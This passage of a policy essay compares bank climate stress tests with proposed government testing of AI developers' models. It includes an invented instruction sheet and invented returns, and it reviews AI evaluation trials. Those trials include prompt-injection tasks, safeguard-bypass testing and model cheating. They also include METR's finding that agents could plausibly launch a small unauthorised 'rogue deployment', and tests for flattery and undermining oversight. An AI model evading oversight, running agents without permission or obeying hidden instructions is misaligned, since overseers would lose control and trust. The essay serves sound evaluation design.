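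This freedom appears to have affected the results. The number of commercial loans with a changed default probability fell from 1,154 in the 100-year version to 991 in the more severe 200-year version. A stronger storm on the same path would damage at least the same buildings as a weaker one, so at least some banks probably used different paths for the two versions. A supervisor who wants to compare participants has to specify the storm's path as well as its strength.

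The bank-chosen hazard better served its purpose of finding where each bank was most exposed. Most banks estimated the damage from many combinations of hazard and region and selected the worst, ending up with hurricanes, floods or wildfires in the Southeast or Southwest. For most of them, the chosen hazard had a larger effect than the common hurricane. A supervisor who had relied on the Northeast alone would have seen a rise of 40 basis points and missed the rise of 260 in the chosen regions. However, the two figures are based on different loans, 5,314 commercial loans in the Northeast and 1,133 in the chosen regions, so they are not evidence that the chosen disasters were six or seven times as severe.

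A firm's choice of worst case also depends on the measure it uses. Most banks ranked hazards by total property damage without insurance. Another approach was to rank them by expected loan losses, which could produce a different worst case if the most severe damage fell on borrowers with small loans. The instructions should therefore name the measure, or at least require each firm to state the one it used.

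Another easily avoided flaw in the design was that the Federal Reserve changed both the amount of warming and the rarity of the loss between the first two severities. The difference in results was therefore not enough to tell which had mattered. The banks generally found that rarity mattered more, because the warming pathways diverge meaningfully only after 2050. The last step changed only insurance, so its results were much easier to interpret.

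### Scenarios as a way to measure hidden exposures

*Designing Stress Scenarios* (Parlatore and Philippon, 2023) explains mathematically what makes a scenario informative. In its model, a regulator does not know how much each of the several banks it oversees would lose if, say, house prices fell, and the banks do not know exactly either. The regulator chooses one or more scenarios, the banks report their estimated losses, and the regulator updates its beliefs and decides how to intervene.

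With two risks, a bank's report has the form

reported loss = *s*₁*x*₁ + *s*₂*x*₂ + error.

Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the severities that the regulator sets for the two risks. The regulator wants to know the exposures, *x*₁ and *x*₂, which are the bank's losses per unit of severity.

A harsher scenario makes the exposure count for more in the reported loss, but it also makes the error larger, because banks have less experience of extreme conditions. For one bank and one risk, the regulator's updating rule reduces to

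remaining uncertainty = *V* / (1 + *s*²*V*/*E*),

where *V* is the variance of the regulator's initial belief about the exposure and *E* is the variance of the bank's error at severity *s*.

Suppose *V* is 1 and the typical size of the error is 1 at severity 1, 1.5 at severity 2 and 5 at severity 4. The mild scenario then removes 50 per cent of the uncertainty, the middle one 64 per cent and the harshest only 39 per cent. So the most informative scenario is severe, but not so extreme that participants are guessing. A 200-year storm without insurance may well have been too extreme for the banks.

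The equation also shows why one scenario is rarely enough. If a bank reports a loss of 10 when both risks strike at severity 1, its exposures could be 7 and 3, or 2 and 8. A second scenario with only the first risk would separate the two exposures, apart from the error. Abdymomunov, Duan and colleagues (2024) likewise warn in *Designing Market Shock Scenarios* that a single scenario could miss vulnerabilities, and they propose a way to capture as much risk as possible with a few scenarios.

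The value of separating the exposures depends on what the regulator can do about them. A regulator who can only set total capital needs to know that the loss is 10 and gains nothing from the breakdown. One who can limit a particular kind of lending needs the breakdown, since an exposure of 7 to house prices may justify a limit on mortgages and an exposure of 2 may not. Parlatore and Philippon fitted their model to American bank data and found that the information from a test was worth less than 7 per cent of the benefit of making bank capital 10 per cent cheaper if the regulator could only adjust capital requirements. It was worth roughly ten times as much if the regulator could act on particular exposures.

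The estimate is based on a single representative bank with two risks, economic growth and property prices, and counts only credit losses. The size of the numbers is therefore a poor guide to other fields. The ranking is more robust, since it held under every calibration tested.

In this model, information has value only because the regulator acts on it later. An exploratory exercise postpones that action, but its designer should still start from the decisions the results might inform. If an authority could one day order a developer to repair a particular safeguard, the exercise needs a scenario that tests that safeguard separately.

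Parlatore and Philippon assume that banks answer truthfully, because a lie would need the cooperation of many employees and the regulator can compare banks with each other. In their model, a bank can lie only "by omission", leaving out information that the regulator did not ask for. Letting each firm choose a scenario partly addresses this, because the firm then has to look for risks that the supervisor did not think of. Parlatore and Philippon also recognise that staff may accept a comfortable result and investigate an alarming one. They argue that a regulator can allow for the average bias this creates, but a regulator running the first exercise of its kind has no record from which to estimate it.

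### A specimen instruction sheet for AI developers

The sheet below is invented. It adapts the Federal Reserve's design to an exercise in which developers test their own models.

1. **Freeze the model.** Use the most capable model that your company had released or was using internally on 1 March 2027, with its standing instructions, tools and safeguards as they were on that day. Record a digital fingerprint of the weights. Do not retrain or adjust the model for this exercise. The authority will send the tasks on 2 March.
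2. **Run the government task set.** It contains 40 tasks in which an attacker tries to break into the simulated network of a power company. Use the tools, time limits and spending limits supplied.
3. **Add the scenario your company fears most.** Choose a misuse or failure of the model other than an attack on a computer network, and write 10 tasks for it. List five other scenarios that you considered and explain how you ranked them.
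4. **Run every task at three severities.** In version A, the attacker uses ordinary requests and the safeguards are on. In version B, the attacker uses the best known methods of getting round safeguards, which are still on. Version C is the same as B with the safeguards off. Run version C only on a closed network that the authority has inspected.
5. **Attempt each task six times at each severity.** Then run the government tasks in version C on the reference model that the authority supplies.
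6. **Keep a log with one row per attempt.** Give the task, severity, model fingerprint, start and finish times, computing cost, outcome, any human help and any cheating by the model. Attach the full transcript. Report success rates with cheating attempts counted as failures, left out, and counted as successes.
7. **Label untested methods.** You may use them. If your company also uses a method to decide whether to release models, attach the evidence that it works.
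8. **Answer four questions.** Who in the company oversees these risks? How did you produce the results? What do you think they mean? What will you do differently? List the data you lacked and any outside tools that you could not check.
9. **Reply by 10 May.** The authority will share anonymised questions and its answers with all participants.

A developer would make 1,140 attempts in all: 720 at the government tasks, 180 at its own tasks and 240 with the reference model. The reference model serves the same purpose as the companies that borrowed from several banks. Every developer tests it on the same tasks, so large differences between their results would suggest differences in how they test.

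Freezing the model the day before the tasks arrive stops a developer from training it on those tasks. Only the attacker's methods change between severities A and B, and only the safeguards change between B and C. These invented results are what three developers might report for the government tasks, out of 240 attempts at each severity.

| | Successes with safeguards on (B) | Successes with safeguards off (C) |
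|---|---|---|
| Developer X | 6 | 96 |
| Developer Y | 84 | 96 |
| Developer Z | 2 | 3 |

Developer X has a capable model that is safe only as long as its safeguards hold. Removing the safeguards changes little for Y, because its safeguards barely work, or for Z, because its model can't do the tasks even without them. The Federal Reserve's pilot produced the same ambiguity. Removing insurance made little difference either because some banks had already assumed low cover or because the damage was too small for insurance to pay out. A reader therefore needs the success rates with and without safeguards, as well as the gap between them.

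### Where the parallel fails

The most serious difference is still that AI has no common unit of loss. A bank can calculate the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the default probability by the size of the loan and the share it would lose. If the default probability on a $10 million loan rises by 260 basis points and the bank would lose 40 per cent of the loan in a default, its expected loss rises by $104,000. The bank can add this to its losses from a flood or a recession and compare the total with its capital.

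The equivalent calculation for an AI model would multiply the number of attempted attacks by the extra chance of success that the model gives each one and by the damage from each success. The exercise provides evidence only about the chance of success, and only on a simulated network. Success rates of 40 per cent on the power company tasks and 5 per cent on tasks about biological weapons cannot be added together, and the lower rate may represent the greater danger. An authority should report the results of each scenario separately and not combine them into a single score.

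Severity is also harder to define. A bank can use records of past storms and climate models to estimate a 200-year loss. No comparable record exists for attacks that use advanced AI, so the sheet describes what the attacker does without giving a probability. For the same reason, a developer cannot find its worst scenario by calculating the damage from hundreds of possibilities, as most of the banks did. It has to rely on judgement, and it may prefer a scenario that it already knows how to handle. The authority can use the list of rejected scenarios to question the developer's choice.

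A bank can leave insurance out of a calculation without changing anything else, because the insurance is a contract separate from the building. Some AI safeguards can be removed in the same way, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests before they reach the model. Others are part of the model, because the developer trained it to refuse such requests. Removing those takes more training, which produces a different model from the frozen one. The instructions would have to say whether "safeguards off" means only switching off the filters or also testing a second version, with its own fingerprint, that was trained not to refuse.

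The banks said they could reduce their risk considerably by changing their lending over time, so holding the loan book fixed tends to overstate losses. Freezing a model can also overstate the danger, because it leaves out the developer's later repairs. But it may just as easily understate the danger, because it also leaves out new tools and better ways of attacking the same model.

Finally, the pilot was about as slow as the British exercise. The Federal Reserve (2024) published its summary more than sixteen months after the date of the loans it described. The specimen sheet gives developers ten weeks, while the banks had more than six months and still found that too short for full audits. A shorter exercise would therefore have to include fewer tasks or accept less checking. Cutting tasks is usually better, because the authority can add tasks in the next round but can do little with unchecked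 results.

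## Reading what firms send back

A return contains a result and evidence of how the firm reached it. In a first exercise, the supervisor should read the evidence first, because a firm that cannot measure a risk may report a small one. The British and euro-area climate exercises both produced large loss figures that the supervisors told readers to treat with caution. The exercises showed much more reliably what the firms knew, what they had guessed and what they had bought from someone else.

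### What British firms reported

The Bank of England's exercise included seven banks and building societies, which made about 70 per cent of bank loans to British households and businesses, and the largest insurers. The Bank of England's *Results of the 2021 Climate Biennial Exploratory Scenario (CBES)* (2022) describes three scenarios, each lasting 30 years:

- **Early Action:** governments steadily raise the price of emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide from about $30 to just under $900 by 2050.
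- **Late Action:** the price stays at $30 until 2030 and then climbs to over $1,000. The sudden change causes a short recession, and British unemployment reaches 8.5 per cent.
- **No Additional Action:** the price does not rise, and the world is 3.3°C warmer than in pre-industrial times by 2050. Scientists would expect that much warming only later in the century, but the Bank brought it forward so that the damage fell within the 30 years.

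The projected losses were equivalent to an average annual drag on profits of about 10 to 15 per cent. Banks did worst under Late Action, where climate risks more than doubled their loss rates and added about £110 billion to their losses. About 40 per cent of this, or £44 billion, fell in the first five years of the transition. The Bank of England concluded that the firms could probably bear the costs of the transition without substantial damage to their capital. But it based that conclusion on the firms' own projections, so the conclusion is no more reliable than the methods they used.

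### Tenfold differences on the same customers

The Bank could compare methods because about a fifth of the banks' most significant corporate lending was to companies that had also borrowed from another participant. For the same customers, the most conservative estimates of the loss rate were on average about ten times the least conservative.

Suppose two banks have each lent £1 billion to the same oil company. One projects a loss of 1 per cent (£10 million) and the other 10 per cent (£100 million). The gap could reflect the banks' judgements and methods or the terms of their loans, as with the shared borrowers in the Federal Reserve's pilot. The Bank of England found both kinds of difference, since banks disagreed about how well customers would carry out their plans to cut emissions and had also made different types of loan.

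The two banks might have combined default probability and the share lost like this:

- First bank: 5% × 20% = 1%
- Second bank: 20% × 50% = 10%

The fourfold difference in default probability is a disagreement about the company, but the difference in the share lost may arise only because the first bank has a claim on a refinery that it could sell after a default. A supervisor who collects only the loss rate cannot distinguish between these differences, so the return should include both the default probability and the share lost, as the Federal Reserve's did.

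The gap between the two banks' estimates, £10 million and £100 million, does not show which is right. The true loss could also lie outside that range, for instance if both banks left out the same cost. The average, £55 million, is no more likely to be correct than either estimate.

Comparing only totals would have hidden most of the disagreement, because the highest total corporate loss rate was typically just twice the lowest. Differences on individual customers can cancel out. If two banks each lend £1 billion to the same two companies, one may project losses of £10 million and £100 million, and the other £100 million and £10 million. Both report £110 million in total, although their projections for each company differ by a factor of ten.

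The Bank's staff also recalculated the losses on shared customers. When they applied the highest loss rate any bank had submitted for each customer to all of that customer's lenders, losses under Early Action rose to 2.3 times the submitted figure. With the lowest rate, losses fell to about a fifth of it. This range describes the uncertainty better than the spread of totals does, but it still measures only how far the participants disagreed. Some of that disagreement came from the design, since the Bank let participants take different approaches so that they would build their own skills.

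### Low figures from weak models

Few of the banks had built their own climate models, and many relied on the same small number of vendors. The general insurers, which cover property and other non-life risks, also used vendors' models, and a large proportion of them could not adjust these models to match the weather and flooding in the Bank's scenario. Those that could typically reported significantly higher losses, so a low figure was often a sign that a firm could not adjust its model.

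The Bank of England's staff made their own estimates for No Additional Action, which were higher than the firms' for both banks and insurers. They thought life insurers' investment losses could be about 50 per cent higher than submitted. British general insurers had projected that their average annual losses would rise by about 50 per cent, but the staff thought the rise could be up to four times as large. At that upper limit, an insurer that now pays out £100 million a year would pay £300 million a year by the end of the scenario, compared with £150 million under the firms' projections.

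The banks' own figures made unchecked warming look considerably less costly than Late Action. The staff estimated that filling some of the gaps in the banks' models would raise corporate loss rates by 40 per cent, enough to make the two scenarios about equally costly. The uncorrected figures would have misled a government that used them to compare climate policies, because the banks had difficulty modelling floods and storms.

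Some flaws made the figures too low, but the Bank, like the Federal Reserve, also used a static balance sheet, which probably pushed up the projected losses over 30 years. The staff's corrections therefore do not show that the overall total was too low.

Missing data affected every participant. Firms often did not know the locations of their customers' factories and offices, which they needed to estimate flood damage. They also lacked standardised figures for value-chain emissions, which are the emissions of a company's suppliers and of the people who use its products. A single bank can do little if its customers do not publish these figures.

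Firms also had gaps in their own data. Banks struggled to assign their large corporate customers to industries. In a separate part of the exercise, the Bank of England gave general insurers seven hypothetical climate lawsuits and asked which of their policies would pay out. Several insurers had difficulty collecting the necessary information, partly because they could not easily sort their own policies by contract wording, a problem that a new disclosure rule for other companies would not have solved.

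### The second round of questions

When the exercise began, the Bank of England had not decided whether to question firms a second time. Its launch document, *Key elements of the 2021 Biennial Exploratory Scenario*, said that results might appear early if it decided against a second round. The Bank held the second round in February 2022, mainly because firms had given little detail in the first about what they would do in each scenario. Most had followed their existing climate plans in all three.

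The new questions changed the assumptions behind those answers. Firms had to suppose that their losses were twice what they had projected and that their competitors were taking the same actions. They also had to explain how they judged whether a customer's plan to cut emissions was credible.

The question about competitors was the most useful. A bank can stop lending to a small oil supplier without much harm if another bank takes over the loan. When the banks had to assume that no other bank would, they recognised that withdrawing credit from smaller borrowers might make them insolvent. None of the firms could have seen this problem in its own figures. The question about doubled losses was less useful. Participants said they would act faster, but they wanted to give up about the same total amount of carbon-intensive business. Not all banks could show that they judged customers' plans systematically.

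A second round is worth planning from the start, particularly for questions that depend on other participants' first-round answers. The Bank's second round did not resolve the disagreement about losses on shared customers, because the Bank used it only to ask about firms' responses.

### What the ECB learned from 104 banks

The ECB built its test around the banks' capabilities. The ECB's *2022 climate risk stress test* (2022) describes three modules:

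1. **A questionnaire** on how each bank tested itself for climate risk, including who was responsible, what data it used and whether anyone audited the work.
2. **Figures on current business**, showing how much income came from 22 high-emission industries and how much the bank's largest customers in each industry emitted.
3. **Loss projections** for a sudden rise in carbon prices over three years, three different climate policies over 30 years, a flood, and a drought with a heatwave.

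The 41 banks that had to complete all of the third module were among the more advanced, so the module's results overstate what the average bank could do.

The questionnaire showed that 59 per cent of the 104 banks had no framework for climate stress tests, meaning no established process for running them. Of the banks that had one, 19 per cent used it to help decide on loans. Regulation Tomorrow's *ECB publishes results of 2022 climate risk stress test* reports the more familiar figure, that "just 20%" of banks consider climate risk when granting loans. But only about 43 banks had a framework, so 19 per cent of them is about eight banks, or 8 per cent of all participants. Other banks may have considered climate risk in lending without a formal stress test, so the share that considered it at all may be higher.

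Having a framework did not guarantee that it was any good. Nearly all the banks with one had a process for validating it, but at three-quarters of these banks the same department developed the framework and checked it. Forty per cent of the banks with a framework had not involved their internal auditors.

Most banks relied heavily on proxies, which are estimates used in place of missing data. Value-chain emissions were the hardest to estimate, and banks sometimes reported widely different figures for the same company because they had used different methods or data providers. About 65 per cent of banks used proxies for buildings' energy ratings, often based on the year of construction or energy costs. They could not assign any rating to 13 per cent of the property that secured their loans.

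The ECB could also find weak models without knowing the true losses, by checking whether a bank's projections changed when the scenario did. In the flood scenario, it told banks to assume that homes lost 19 per cent of their value in areas of medium flood risk and 45 per cent in areas of high risk. A €200,000 mortgage on a home worth €250,000 before the flood would then equal 99 per cent of the home's value in a medium-risk area and 145 per cent in a high-risk area. Yet the banks' projections did not always distinguish clearly between the two areas.

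The same weakness appeared in the long scenarios. Default probabilities for most industries hardly differed between an orderly and a disorderly transition, even though some industries shrank far more in the disorderly one. The ECB judged that around 10 per cent of the banks that made projections had ignored climate factors, another 10 per cent were fairly advanced, and the rest were in between.

### Why the ECB thought €70 billion was too low

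The 41 banks projected combined losses of about €70 billion from the three-year rise in carbon prices, the flood, and the drought and heatwave. The ECB believed that this significantly understated the risk, for four reasons:

- The scenarios contained no recession. In the three-year scenario, the European Union's economy still grew by 7.4 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent without the rise in carbon prices.
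- The banks' data and models captured climate risk only crudely.
- The ECB did not replace low projections with its own figures, as it may in an ordinary stress test.
- The loans and investments in the test were only about a third of the 41 banks' total.

The ECB's case is convincing overall, but it does not provide a better estimate. Tripling the €70 billion to cover the missing two-thirds would assume that they carried as much climate risk as the high-emission industries the ECB chose to test. The banks also probably overstated some losses. Most left insurance and government disaster aid out of their drought projections, and fewer than a quarter allowed for private insurance in their flood projections.

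From March to June 2022, the ECB compared each bank's figures with those of its peers and questioned the banks in three rounds, in some cases requiring them to change their submissions. These checks made gross mistakes less likely, but they could not supply data that the banks did not have.

### A checklist for reading returns

A strange or missing figure can have at least four causes, and each calls for a different response from the authority.

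| Cause | Typical sign | How to check | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing data | The firm leaves a blank or declares a proxy, and others do the same | Find out whether anyone holds the figure | Arrange access or set a reporting standard |
| Missing skill | The result hardly changes with the scenario, or is far from everyone else's on an identical case | Give the firm a case that the authority has worked through itself | Offer training or shared tools, and set the result aside |
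| Different assumptions | Firms disagree until someone recalculates their results on the same basis | Recalculate all returns with one definition | Define the term in the next round |
| Low effort | The firm copies old text, omits records or gives every scenario the same answer | Send specific questions with a deadline | Require the firm to redo the work, and penalise it if the law allows |

The authority should consider low effort last, because it is an accusation and can look like a lack of skill. Many of the ECB's banks reported the same strategy under every scenario, perhaps because they hadn't bothered to think about the differences or didn't know how to. The ECB also found that in each area it assessed, at least some banks had coped satisfactorily. If a comparable firm managed a task, the state of the science doesn't explain another participant's failure, although worse data or fewer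 staff might.

### Three invented returns from AI developers

Suppose three new developers, P, Q and R, follow the specimen instruction sheet in the previous section. Each makes 240 attempts to break into the simulated power company with the reference model and 240 with its own model, with safeguards off for both. The authority's staff have already run the reference model on the same tasks and succeeded 60 times. They also rescore the developers' transcripts using their own definition of success.

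| | Reference model: reported | Reference model: rescored | Own model: reported | Own model: rescored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer P | 58 | 58 | 90 | 90 |
| Developer Q | 12 | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| Developer R | 14 | 61 | 20 | 88 |

Results for the reference model show why it would be a mistake to rank the developers' own models by their reported results alone, which would make Q's the least dangerous and P's by far the most. Chance would typically move a count of 60 by no more than about 7, so P's 58 is within the normal range and Q's 12 is far below it.

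Developer P appears to have run the tests well, but it did not report how its safeguards perform when a cloud company hosts the model for customers. P explains that the cloud company keeps those records, and it attaches the request it made for them. Q's and R's reports have the same gap. The authority should ask the cloud company for the missing data.

**Developer Q** kept complete records and spent its full computing budget. The transcripts show that its software kept cutting off the tools' output, so the model could not see the results of its own commands. Q noticed and tried three repairs, but none worked. Q's problem is a lack of skill, and its 15 successes are almost no evidence of how dangerous its model is. Q found only a fifth of the successes with the reference model, but the authority cannot correct Q's figure by multiplying it by five, because the same fault may hinder one model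 much more than another. Q has to fix its software and run the tests again.

Developer R counted an attempt as a success only if the attacker cut off the electricity, while the authority's staff also counted taking control of the network. When the staff rescore the transcripts, R's model turns out to be about as capable as P's. The authority is at fault for the discrepancy because its instruction sheet never defined success.

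For the scenario it feared most, R sends ten tasks that are one task with the names changed, and its list of rejected scenarios repeats an old public report word for word. When the authority asks about this, R sends ten well-designed tasks within a week. This suggests R could have done the work the first time, so the most likely explanation is low effort. The authority should still ask who did the original work and how long they had. One return can contain several of these problems, so the authority should diagnose each answer separately rather than give the developer a single grade.

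### Whether firms changed without a penalty

Both supervisors believed that their exercises had improved the firms' work, and the ECB also had some figures. In November 2021, it reported that about 25 per cent of banks had carried out a one-off climate test or similar analysis, and 13 per cent had begun to include climate in their regular stress tests. In the 2022 exercise, 41 per cent said they had a framework. The questions were different, so the ECB treats the comparison as only indicative. The banks also knew that the ECB would score their answers, which gave them a reason to describe unfinished work generously.

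A bank's lending is better evidence than its answers to a questionnaire, because the bank gains or loses money when it changes its lending. In *Climate stress tests, bank lending, and the transition to the carbon-neutral economy*, Fuchs, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) treated the French pilot of 2020 as a natural experiment, an event that researchers can study much like an experiment even though they did not arrange it. They combined records of syndicated loans, which several banks make jointly to one borrower, with data on the borrowers' emissions and environmental performance.

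Banks that took part in the pilot increased their lending to companies with high emissions but charged them higher interest rates. They also collected new information about climate risk and lent more for green purposes. The higher rates would make sense if the banks had begun to factor climate risk into the price of their loans. The increase in lending to companies with high emissions is harder to explain, and it means the pilot did not cut off money to polluters.

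The effect on the borrowers was limited. In an October 2023 version of the study, Fuchs and colleagues reported that borrowers made more commitments to reduce emissions and were more likely to evaluate the environmental effects of their projects, but did not reduce their direct emissions or drop suppliers with poor environmental records.

The design also leaves the cause uncertain. Banks volunteered for the pilot, so those that joined may already have been planning to pay more attention to climate. According to *Climate Stress Tests*, an article by the climate consultancy Carbone 4, the nine participating groups held 85 per cent of the French banking sector's assets. That left few similar French banks for comparison. The pilot also coincided with the pandemic, which disrupted lending everywhere. Syndicated loans go mainly to large companies, so the findings may not apply to small ones.

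*Bank lending implications of climate stress tests*, an ECB working paper, examined individual loans in the euro area and found nearly the opposite. After the 2022 test, participating banks significantly reduced credit to high-emission industries compared with non-participating banks. The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change among non-participants from the change among participants. If, for example, lending to these industries fell by 8 per cent at participating banks and 3 per cent at the others, the estimated effect would be a fall of 5 percentage points. The estimate is correct only if lending by both groups would have changed by the same amount without the test.

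The different samples may explain part of the contrast, since the euro-area study found that smaller borrowers suffered more and the French data contain few of them. That does not explain why lending to large polluters rose in France. Together, the studies suggest that banks can change their lending after an exercise that has no effect on capital requirements, but not that a supervisor can predict the direction of the change. They also don't show that banks change without any pressure, because the ECB gave each bank individual feedback and used the findings in its annual assessment.

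Only the banks that had performed best in the ECB's test cut their high-emission lending significantly, and this is the most important finding for the design of an AI exercise. If AI developers behaved the same way, an exercise without penalties would mainly improve those that were already careful, and the authority would need another way to get the rest to improve. The authority would also struggle to measure the exercise's effect, since including every leading developer leaves none for comparison. The best substitute for a comparison group is to record each developer's practices before announcing the exercise, and again a year later, including how many staff test for dangerous capabilities and how often the test results delay a release.

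## Running the exercise on AI developers' models

Developers P, Q and R are fictional, and their exercise ran more smoothly than a real one probably would. Since 2024, several trials have tested parts of this design on real AI systems. None of the trials in the table combined a government organiser, several leading AI developers and a common set of tasks.

| Trial | Organiser | Subject | Several developers on equal terms? |
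|---|---|---|---|
| Third joint testing exercise, 2025 | Public institutes of eight countries and the European Commission | Models chosen by the institutes, which did not name them | No, the institutes ran every test themselves |
| ARIA 0.1, report in 2025 | US government standards institute | Seven applications from five organisations | Partly: common instructions, but scores not comparable |
| Global AI Assurance Pilot, 2025 | Singapore government body and its non-profit subsidiary | Applications from 17 organisations | No, different firms tested different applications |
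| Anthropic–OpenAI exercise, 2025 | The two companies | Each other's public models | No, each company used its own tests |
| Frontier risk pilot, 2026 | METR, a non-profit | Internal models of four developers | Broadly yes: each gave the same kinds of access |
| Testing agreements, 2026 | US Commerce Department | Models of five developers | Separate agreements, with no common exercise announced in them |

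### The public institutes' joint exercise

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its counterparts abroad form the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which runs joint tests to improve its members' methods. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes an earlier round, which tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The third round, the largest so far, tested agents, which are AI systems that plan, use tools and carry out tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that agent testing was so new that the institutes cared less about the scores than about the problems they met in producing them.

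Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. This part had 156 tasks in each of nine languages. They included openly harmful requests, harmless requests with a malicious instruction hidden in a file the agent had to read, and vague requests that an agent could easily handle unsafely. On average across the languages, one model handled about 46 per cent of the tasks safely and the other about 23 per cent.

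Each model attempted each task only once in each language. With 156 tasks, chance alone could move a pass rate of 46 per cent by about 8 points either way. Many of the differences between languages are therefore too small to mean much.

The annotators who marked the results also disagreed about what was safe. For example, they disputed whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it, which determines whether an agent that completes the task passes or fails. Some annotators forced a pass or a fail onto unclear cases, while others readily marked them as impossible to assess. That may be why the Canadian appendix gives one model an English pass rate of 57.1 per cent and the French appendix gives it 60 per cent.

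The institutes also tried two other models as judges, which would be a cheap way to mark thousands of transcripts. The judges disagreed with the human annotators on 15 to 41 per cent of tasks, depending on the judge and the language, and were usually more lenient. When one task asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, the judges classified the request as benign. The institutes already knew which requests were malicious, so the French institute removed that question from the judges' instructions.

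Wrong passes and wrong fails can cancel out in the total, much as the British banks' differences on individual customers did. An authority that uses a model as a judge should therefore compare each of the model's labels with a person's label for the same item.

A model can also seem safe because it is incompetent. The Canadian team found both models harder to trick with hidden instructions in Farsi than in English. It suspected that the models were worse at following Farsi instructions, and it expects them to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language. Testers therefore need to measure capability alongside safety.

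### How much the cyber results varied

AISI led the cybersecurity part, which it ran with the European Commission's AI Office and Australia. They tested two openly released models, E and F, on 119 security puzzles from two public collections, with ten attempts at each puzzle. On the easier collection, model E solved 49 per cent of the puzzles in some attempts but not in others, and model F did so for 57 per cent. Two testers who each ran the same model once on the same puzzle would therefore often have got opposite results.

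Seah and colleagues found that uncertainty about the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so the six attempts in the specimen instruction sheet are about enough. The number of attempts also affects which question the test answers. Suppose a model solves a puzzle in 30 per cent of attempts, independently each time. Its chance of solving the puzzle at least once in six attempts is

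1 − 0.7⁶ = 88 per cent.

The 88 per cent figure matters more if an attacker can keep trying, and the 30 per cent figure if a failed attempt would expose the attacker. A return should include enough data to calculate both.

The test environment had faults. In one transcript, an agent looked for a file under a name that did not match the file in its folder. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 13 per cent of model E's failed attempts and 40 per cent of model F's. The puzzles could still be solved in other ways, but the faults may have made both models look weaker than they were.

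Some failures were easy to misread as a shortage of tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes). Model E used up its allowance of 2.5 million tokens in about 81 per cent of its failed attempts at the harder puzzles, but doubling the allowance produced almost no extra successes. Model F tended to give up long before it reached the limit.

Even the report's conclusions need checking. In its statistical analysis, model E did worse as the testers raised the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, and model F was unaffected. The list of best practices at the end reverses the two models, so a tester who read only the list would adjust the temperature for the wrong one.

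The three institutes used a common baseline to match their set-ups and then divided the variations among themselves. Their results therefore show more about how settings affect a score than about whether the institutes would get the same score independently. The reference model in the specimen instruction sheet would make it possible to check whether they do.

### Trials in which companies took part

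*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested seven AI applications from five organisations under one set of instructions. Each application did one or more of three harmless tasks: discussing a television series without spoilers, planning a meal and planning a trip. These tasks stood in for more serious ones. An application that gives away a plot twist, for example, might also give away private or dangerous information. Using harmless tasks made the pilot very safe, but success at withholding spoilers is weak evidence about how a model would handle a request for help with a weapon.

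NIST tested the applications with prepared prompts, with people trying to make them break their rules, and with people using them normally. Annotators then labelled 508 conversations. The report's appendices (NIST, 2025) list 964 responses on whether an application had broken its rules: 185 were yes, 445 were no, 111 were from annotators who could not tell, and 223 had no answer because of the annotator's reply to an earlier question. About a third of the responses therefore contained no verdict, although the subjects were television, food and travel. In a smaller set of labels that NIST calls calibrated, 18 per cent of the verdicts were yes, compared with 29 per cent in the uncalibrated set.

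The results also depended heavily on the type of test. NIST combined the labels and the testers' questionnaires into risk scores, with 10 as the highest risk. One meal planner scored 6.30 on the prepared prompts, 3.39 when people tried to break it and 2.80 in ordinary use. One trip planner scored lowest on the prepared prompts, at 0.72, and highest when people tried to break it, at 2.88. No single type of test would have found the worst result for both. NIST warns against comparing these applications' scores with each other, since each application did a different job.

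Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024) published the instructions for participants in *The NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* on 21 May 2024 and had revised the submission requirements by 5 June. They listed such changes at the front of the plan. In September 2026, NIST published a manual for planning evaluations of the same type.

Singapore's pilot also tested finished applications. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the government's media and technology regulator, matched 17 organisations that had deployed AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms, according to its *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*. Singapore's Economic Development Board reported that the organisers concluded human experts were essential at every stage, from designing tests to interpreting results. Because different firms tested different applications, the pilot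 could not establish whether two firms would reach the same verdict on the same application.

The pilot's stated aim was to work out good testing practice, and the follow-up was voluntary too. The AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* describes a starter kit of guidelines on four risks: made-up answers, undesirable content, disclosure of data and vulnerability to attack. In July 2025 the organisers turned the pilot into a *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), an ongoing scheme that connects companies with testers. Such a pilot suits a government that wants to build a testing industry, but it leaves out the developers of the underlying models.

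In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their in-house evaluations on the other's public models, with some external safeguards switched off (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, 2025). The evaluations tested for tendencies such as flattering the user, helping with misuse and undermining oversight. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), no model appeared seriously misaligned, but several of OpenAI's were more willing than its o3 model to cooperate with misuse.

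The exercise showed that direct competitors can agree on access without a government forcing them to. But the two companies used different tests, so their results could not be ranked against each other. The results also aged quickly, because OpenAI had already launched a newer model, GPT-5 (OpenAI, 2025), by the time the companies published them in August.

### Equal access for one tester

METR's pilot in early 2026 came closest to a common exercise for leading developers, although no government ran it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether AI agents that developers use internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and information about how they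 used and monitored those models. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not have made it very hard to shut down.

The pilot is good evidence that developers can supply unreleased models and sensitive records when they want to. METR also kept more control than under some earlier arrangements, which had required it to submit certain reports for the companies' approval. In the pilot, the companies had no right to approve the final report, but they could have their non-public information removed or anonymised.

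Developers could also leave the pilot without anyone outside it knowing, at any point before they approved the use of their information. A reader who sees four participants therefore cannot tell whether a fifth dropped out after a bad result. This option may have helped persuade companies to join, but a public authority shouldn't copy it. An authority can let a developer leave and still publish that it left.

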